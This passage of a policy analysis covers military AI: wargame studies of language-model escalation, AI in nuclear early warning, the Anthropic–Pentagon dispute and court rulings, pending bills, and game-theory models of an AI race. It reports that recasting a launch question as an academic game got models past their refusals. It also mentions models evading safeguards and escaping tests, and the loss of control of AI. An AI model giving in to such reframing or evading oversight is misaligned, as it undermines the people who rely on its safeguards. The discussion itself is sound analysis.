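The finding is encouraging, although it comes from one small model and ten games per setting, and escalation scores still rose over the 14 days. But if fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, an officer who words a question carelessly may increase it, as Touchent did just by telling Claude to reason in English. A military service could set the instructions centrally, prevent users from changing them, and test that version.

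Less escalatory advice is not always better. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. In Payne's games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took territory from it. A model that always recommends restraint could similarly encourage an aggressor.

### From a game to a real crisis

People who know they are playing a game may take risks they would avoid in life. A model has nothing to lose in either case, so the relevant difference is between the text it receives in the game and the text it would receive in a real crisis. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. His launch rates therefore describe models whose usual refusals the framing had bypassed. Those refusals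 are somewhat reassuring, but a planner would rarely ask a model whether to start a nuclear war. The planner would ask which bases to hit, how long the enemy would take to respond and what the options were, and a model might answer each of these questions without refusing.

Real advisers can also suggest options they weren't given. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of answers on crises. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Leaving that option out made the models look somewhat tougher in the main results. A missing option can't explain why Payne's models never made concessions, because he gave them eight ways to do so.

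The model versions tested go out of date quickly. Payne used Claude Sonnet 4 in a paper published in February, and by August Touchent was testing Sonnet 4.6. If the Pentagon came close to its goal of fielding new models within 30 days of release, troops would already have stopped using most of the models tested. None of the three 2026 studies included Grok, which is available on GenAI.mil. A military system also has its own instructions, documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs a separate evaluation. The test methods carry over better, since testers now know to repeat each question, change the country, add a deadline and try another language.

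There is little evidence that models are quicker than people to use nuclear weapons, though they are often said to be more trigger-happy, including in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms control officials. None of the 2026 experiments had human players. Lamparth and colleagues included human players but offered no nuclear options, and in the passage Touchent quotes, they say only that models' responses "can be more aggressive".

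Comparing the models with human players would not settle the matter, because experts disagree sharply with one another and also know that nobody will die. Rivera and colleagues cite research from years before language models played wargames, which found that games relying heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. The format may make all players less careful. History is no better as a standard, as Payne acknowledges, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and we know only the crises that leaders survived. For decision support, a more useful experiment would put teams of officers through the same crisis, some with a model and some without, and compare their decisions.

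### Early warning, planning and launch

Strategic Command runs US nuclear forces through the nuclear command network, which also includes the satellites and radars used to detect an attack. The military could add AI to several parts of this network, each with different risks.

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. During the Cold War, a flock of geese once looked like a Soviet bombing raid, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. A program that caught such errors sooner would make everyone safer. But no country has ever faced a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test such a program on simulated attacks, which may not look like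 a real one.

Planners have more time, since in peacetime they can check an AI-generated list of targets for months, and a mistake need not cause a crisis. The danger grows when they plan for what the Pentagon calls "left of launch", stopping an enemy's missiles before they take off. The New Republic reports that AI increasingly helps predict launches and identify what US forces could disable beforehand. A false prediction could lead the United States to start the war it was trying to prevent. Even an accurate system could be dangerous if a rival feared losing its missiles and fired them first. The former officials on ChinaTalk also discussed whether AI might one day make it possible to find the submarines that countries count on for retaliation.

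Hardly anyone in the American debate wants AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Automating part of the process is an old idea, though. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were dead.

For now the Pentagon seems to be in no hurry to pursue nuclear uses of AI. In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence, planning and office work. Some work continues, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers.

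### What the United States has promised

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Neither commitment sets detailed rules for software. The Senate committee's draft bill would go further by banning AI launch decisions.

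Most other nuclear powers have made similar promises. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine have done so, all except Israel and North Korea. China made its commitment jointly with the United States in November 2024.

Commanders of US Strategic Command want AI all the same. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that Adm. Richard Correll, the current commander, told the command's annual symposium that integrating AI was part of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation, along with renewing the command network and all three kinds of nuclear forces. His predecessor, Gen. Anthony Cotton, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Most critics would accept that, but they worry about how AI is used before the president decides.

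### If only a human may decide

Suppose a satellite detects heat that could be a missile launch, and no radar has confirmed it. The same readings could produce a summary that reads "possible launch, unconfirmed" or one that reads "launch likely, 12 minutes to impact, two response options ready". Only the president can give the order in either case, but the second summary makes waiting feel much more dangerous.

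In the scenario from Payne's games in which Gemini chose all-out war, it was told that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the enemy was in the final stage of preparing an attack. Gemini could not check this. A president with a few minutes and one screen of information might be little better able to check it, and automation bias would make the warning harder to doubt.

Presidents have always depended on summaries written by other people, who also make mistakes and have their own views. The best argument for using AI in early warning is that it could give a president more time to think if it recognised false alarms faster than a tired crew. That argument could be right, but only if the military leaves that time to the president instead of filling it with more options.

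The 2022 promise covers "informing" the president as well as carrying out the order, so it goes further than a ban on automated launch. But an officer who reads an AI-written summary and passes it on still counts as a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. These could include showing officers the sensor readings beside any AI summary, or requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor that does not feed the same model.

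Strategic Command could test such safeguards by running warning crews through simulated alarms, with and without AI. Some alarms would be false and others would signal a simulated attack. It would count how often each crew reported an attack that was not happening, how often it missed one that was, and how many minutes the president would have left to decide.

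## Whether the Pentagon, the companies or Congress should set the limits

Nearly everyone in the American debate accepts that a person must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and both the Biden administration and Congress have put that principle in writing. People disagree about who should set the limits on other military uses. Anthropic tried to set two limits in its contract, but the Pentagon replied that it would accept none from a supplier beyond what the law requires. The dispute reached two courts while Congress was still drafting its own rules.

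### How a contract became a lawsuit

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that three other companies received contracts of the same size.

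By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger. Its counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance while the restrictions were in force.

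The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause.

Earlier that month, US forces had captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether its model, Claude, had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Claude was then the only model cleared for classified work, and Emil Michael said the Pentagon's leaders realised with a shock how dependent they were on one supplier.

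Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

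At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made formal determinations under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Michael and Amodei kept emailing until 4 March, and even after the announcements the Pentagon told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

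The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By November, Michael said, the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

### Were the two limits wise?

Anthropic defended the limit on weapons with evidence from training and testing. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, has said something similar about all current language models.

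One reason for the limit on surveillance was reliability, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei mainly argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An official may lawfully read a public post or look up an address, but a model could combine millions of such details into a file on almost everyone, even if each step was legal.

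In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. If he was right, the limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon's plans. But his assurance about weapons described only what the Pentagon intended. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore agrees in advance to whatever a later secretary permits within the law.

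The Pentagon can reply that the limits would be hard to apply. The space-based interceptor in Michael's example would have about 90 seconds to act, and it is unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" would cover a weapon that destroys a missile with nobody aboard. Foreign intelligence collection also picks up messages to and from Americans, so analysts would need to know at what point it becomes "mass" collection.

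The limit on weapons looks sensible for present models, since no public test has shown that a language model can safely choose targets without a person. It would have been more useful if it had included a definition and a test for one day lifting it. The limit on surveillance is harder to judge because the need for it depends on how large the gaps in the law are, and Congress could make it unnecessary by closing them.

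### May a supplier impose them?

Even if a limit is wise, a company may be the wrong body to set it. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither chooses the people who run Anthropic. The Pentagon's strongest practical argument is that a refusal could come during an operation. Michael asked what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next one and left troops at risk. He also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it gave the military false answers or ignored instructions.

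Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claims only that a seller may decline to sell its product for certain purposes. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it did not like the terms. Some of the company's critics accept part of this argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of software that missions depend on.

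The effect of a company's limit depends on how the company enforces it. If the limit exists only in a contract and an officer breaks it, the software keeps running and lawyers argue about the breach later. The California court found that Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was this kind of limit. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used the model. A monitor on the government version of Claude recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the monitor could not intervene.

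A limit trained into the model raises a different problem, because the model could refuse in the middle of a task. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave great weight to Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. He noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The best-documented case was in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the fix.

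This is weak evidence that the military version would fail in combat, though Anthropic could train a later version to refuse more requests. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after deployment. The appeals court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

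The two sides also disagree about the Maduro raid. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, but Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation that was under way. Anthropic's question may have seemed routine to the employee who asked it but alarmed officers who were relying on the model.

The Pentagon could reduce the risk of a refusal, without needing Anthropic's consent, by testing each new version of a model before installing it, keeping the old version until the new one passes, and having another supplier's model ready. These steps would make it much harder for any supplier to stop an operation, but they would not settle who should set the limits.

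### What OpenAI and the other companies accepted

Michael turned to OpenAI to end the dependence on one supplier, and OpenAI reached a deal that Ma describes as similar to Anthropic's. Elon Musk's xAI also gained access to classified systems. In March Michael said he wanted to give every supplier "the same exact terms". In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

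OpenAI nonetheless says its contracts contain limits. The company's July statement of principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions". If the contracts do contain these limits, the Pentagon accepted all three from OpenAI after rejecting the first two from Anthropic.

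One explanation may be that OpenAI's clauses forbid only what law and Pentagon policy already forbid, which would leave the Pentagon to decide what they mean. Or the Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI not to enforce its limits through training. OpenAI's brief description does not show which explanation is right. It also does not define "direct," so it is unclear whether the clause would cover the drone-swarm entry that would use an OpenAI model to relay a commander's orders.

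The agreement divided people inside the company. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned in March. She said AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they got.

Companies can also drop the limits they set for themselves, as Google did with its promise not to use AI for weapons. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. If only one company insists on a limit, the Pentagon can give the work to another that doesn't.

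### Was the designation a lawful response?

The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from Anthropic. Even Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for the company in California, wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. The designation also barred contractors from using Claude in defence work.

There is a serious reason for wanting to do that, because cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from a weapon that a contractor had built it into. Michael made this point on CNBC in November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, and that weapons developers make up the Pentagon's supply chain. This does not describe the Pentagon contract well, since Anthropic had agreed to remove all but two restrictions. He may have been thinking of the commercial terms,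 which some contractors would use.

The Pentagon relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The appeals court upheld it 2–1 on 25 September |

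Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. The only official justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. She also noted that, days before declaring Anthropic a national security risk, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model when she ruled.

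Katsas reached the opposite conclusion on the second law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its function. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he considered manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, though he accepted that the company had "noble intentions". He thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions.

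Differences in the wording of the two laws explain why one designation could fail in court and the other survive, but not why one court saw retaliation and the other an ordinary contract dispute. The courts reviewed different actions, but Lin drew much of her evidence from the public statements and threats that came before both designations.

At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas, called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a good reason to be careful with any language model, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

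The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being called a national security threat. She thought Congress passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Her reading better fits the law's purpose, though the words "any person" support the majority's reading.

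If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, any company that does this could face the same finding. The law offers some protection, because the secretary must find that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. One milder measure might have been to require contractors to supply software without usage limits. But according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour.

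The ruling may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that American firms would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*).

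The full court does not seem to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction. Until the court acts, contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts. Steptoe writes that the Pentagon had already told certain contractors to remove Anthropic products from some systems and deliveries, and Steptoe expects the Pentagon to press harder.

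### How former officials and think tanks divided

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeals court and one supported the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta filed in support of the company with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Anthropic also had support from outside the political left, including from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. In California, the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

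The count is a poor measure of officers' opinions, though. People who agree with the government can leave the case to its lawyers, and serving officers can't easily file against their own secretary. Many briefs may also have opposed only the designation. A retired general could think the Pentagon should decide how it uses AI and still object to treating an American company like a foreign saboteur.

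On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the group had served in administrations of both parties, but these three held those posts under Democratic presidents.

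The officials argued that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal finding and found his reasons afterwards. They wrote that a proper review would have identified a specific threat and considered alternatives before acting. They also warned that companies would be less willing to build safeguards, and that the government could lose access to models such as Mythos. Lin's findings support the complaint about procedure. OpenAI's published limits are some evidence so far against the prediction about safeguards.

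Thayer, whose brief was the only one supporting the Pentagon, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" must not end judicial review. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. According to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, his institute filed again in November and used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI against the company. The argument has some force, because a company that calls its products dangerous should expect customers to treat them as dangerous, although Anthropic cites the same danger as its reason for the limits.

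One can reject both a company veto and the designation. Under this view, the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, Anthropic could still sell to everyone else, and public authorities would set the limits. Shanahan comes close to this view, since he wanted common rules for all suppliers instead of a public fight with one.

### What Congress has proposed

Legislation would answer Michael's objection to a company veto and also bind companies that never asked for limits. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for strong safeguards in the next defence act.

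The defence act for fiscal 2026 authorised the testing sandbox and joint evaluation team that the Pentagon was late in setting up. These provisions could help determine whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, but the department still decides whether to use it.

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill on frontier models that the Pentagon already uses. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being told to.

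They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and a serious flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days of realising it was serious. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

Gillibrand presents the bill as a safeguard against catastrophe, while Banks wants to stop insider threats and theft by adversaries. The same reports could serve both aims, which may explain why the two senators agree. The bill would give the Pentagon better information than it had in its dispute with Anthropic. But its main duties fall on the companies, and the measures Vincent describes would not bar any military use or specify what the Pentagon must do after a bad report. The bill's security guidance would be voluntary.

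The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 comes closest to setting limits on use. Besides banning AI launch decisions, as Liang reported, it would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop those requirements on its own. But the Pentagon would still decide what "appropriate" human judgment means, and a law that followed the directive closely would be less strict than Anthropic's limit because it would not ban fully autonomous weapons. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon than the Senate committee's did.

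Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one. In early December negotiators were working on a final text, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. It was still unclear which AI provisions would survive. Support for the Autonomous Warfare Command looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

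The main obstacle to agreement was the total defence budget rather than AI, followed by how Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran, according to the Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Republicans have reason to reach agreement while they still control both chambers. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and surveillance, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

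Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, including the one from Banks and Gillibrand. Democrats wrote most of the Senate draft's language on autonomous weapons, so they could bring it back with a majority in both chambers. Trump could still veto it, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him.

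## Whether there is an arms race and what restraint would cost

Any limits that Congress passes will bind American forces and companies but not Chinese ones. Trump, Hegseth and others who say the United States must win an AI race see that as a reason to have as few limits as possible. Holding back can be ruinous in some kinds of race but does little harm in others, so the strength of their argument depends on whether there is a race and what kind it is.

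### Does the competition fit the definition?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth has to result from military competition between the countries rather than pressures at home, and the rivals need roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10% and possibly as high as 20–25%.

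Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He accepted that the United States and China were arguably the right kind of rivals, but found that they spent far too little on military AI to be in an arms race. AI research and development took about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal 2020, and in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1%. He also objected in the paper that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon.

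Total military spending did not meet the test in 2025 either. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) reports that China's spending rose by 7.4% to an estimated $336 billion, a fast increase but below Wallace's threshold, while US spending fell by 7.5% to $954 billion. The US decline may not reflect what the Pentagon bought for its own forces, because the United States was cutting military aid to other countries (SIPRI, *Military expenditure*, 2026).

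The US administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence for fiscal 2027, 42% more than this year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But $350 billion of that depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Without it, the increase would be about 9% before inflation, just under the threshold. Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, called such a bill "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

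The best case for calling this an arms race rests on drones. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, roughly 240 times the previous year's funding, which would meet any definition of an arms race based on spending growth. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of this is in the regular budget and that the rest may be a one-year surge. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee has approved only the $1 billion. Even that would more than quadruple the group's funding, though such growth is easier from a small base.

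In October, Hegseth was still asking Congress for a one-time investment of about $50 billion, most of which would not go to AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down what appears to be the same request. It includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, but only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

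The reason for the build-up also matters under Wallace's definition. In November, Emil Michael said the US stockpile had reached about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expected to build eight to ten million this year, Hindustan Times reported. He said the war in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed". American planners may well have China in mind when they buy drones, but a war between two other countries persuaded them to build up the stockpile.

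China's side is harder to measure. CSET found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the military's requests to suppliers covered command, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The Chinese military evidently wants AI for many of the same jobs as the Pentagon. But a count of contracts does not measure how much money they involve or how fast the total is growing.

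Some writers use "race" in a looser sense. In the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, Frederick Kempe argues that the United States and China are competing over how societies will think, work and make decisions, not over a single superweapon. *AI and Arms Races*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, objects that the metaphor obscures these wider effects and leaves unclear how to measure who is ahead. Judging by the publicly available figures, "arms race" does not yet describe military AI, but it could soon describe drones if Congress provides the money and China responds.

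### How both sides can end up less safe

Rivals can make each other less safe without spending enough to qualify as an arms race. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is the better term for the competition in military AI. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose the Pentagon automates its battle planning to react faster to a Chinese attack. Chinese commanders now have less time to respond to an American attack, so they automate too. Neither side has gained an advantage, and both have less time to stop a mistake.

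The political scientist Charles Glaser adds that making a rival less secure can be reasonable because it may deter an attack, and that competing can be sensible even if the rival arms in response. It becomes a problem when the response leaves both sides worse off. Fear of French work on poison gas helped persuade Germany to develop chemical weapons before and during the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

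Scharre's main worry about AI is speed. Automated trading has caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse before people can react. Regulators now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but nobody could halt a war that way.

He also fears that armed forces will skip tests to get a system into service before a rival does. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 US service members. But the programme manager blamed the missed tests on a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so ending an arms race would not by itself make the Pentagon's testing thorough.

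AI is also harder to count than ships or missiles. Scharre told Rodriguez that a state has no good way, short of fighting, to find out whether its software for coordinating drones is better than its rival's. A cautious planner may then assume the worst. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) notes that American scientists built the atomic bomb because they believed they were racing Nazi Germany. Better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project, which took 0.4% of US economic output in 1944. It could also have kept the Soviet Union from stealing the project's secrets so early.

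### Two views of the same choice

Game theorists use payoff tables to work out each side's best choice, given what the other might do. In the tables below, a country that "races" develops frontier AI as fast as it can, and a country that "restrains" holds back from developing models it may be unable to control. The scores are invented. Higher scores are better, and the American score comes first in each cell.

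The scores in this table ignore the possibility of losing control of AI:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **United States races** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 2 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 4 although both would have got 6 by holding back. Trust does not help, because a country certain that its rival will hold back still does best by racing. Only a penalty for cheating would change the result.

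Now suppose that each country that races has a 30% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster for both countries and give each a score of 0. If only one country races, the scores from the previous table apply only 70% of the time. If both race, the chance that neither loses control is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 5.6 |
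| **United States races** | 5.6, 1.4 | 2, 2 |

The United States now does better to restrain if China does (6 rather than 5.6), but it should still race if China races (2 rather than 1.4). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare. Trust now matters because, with these scores, restraint is the better choice only for a country that thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to restrain too.

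The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which restraint is each side's best choice if the other also shows restraint, once the chance of losing control passes 25%. Above 50%, restraint is best whatever the rival does. These thresholds depend on how bad losing control would be. Scoring it at −10 instead of 0 lowers the first threshold to about 11%.

This accounts for much of the disagreement over pacing, and it could lead people who agree about China's character to recommend opposite policies. A Pentagon official who thinks engineers can fix the faults that let AI agents escape their tests will see a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would be foolish to slow down first. Dario Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* take the danger of losing control much more seriously, so they think both countries would want to keep to a joint slowdown.

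Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone is safer if all slow down, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both tables fit that description. They differ in whether a country would still want to race if it knew that its rival had stopped.

But belief in the danger is not enough to make a country hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. In the stag hunt, someone who thinks defeat is as bad as the disaster would need to be more than 80% sure that China would hold back before doing the same. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test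 would ignite the atmosphere.

Mutual restraint also has economic costs. Axios says that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. If mutual restraint caused a slump that cut its score from 6 to 5, a country would again do better by racing alone, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

### More racers and better information

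Holding back gets harder when there are more than two racers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much harder, using a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

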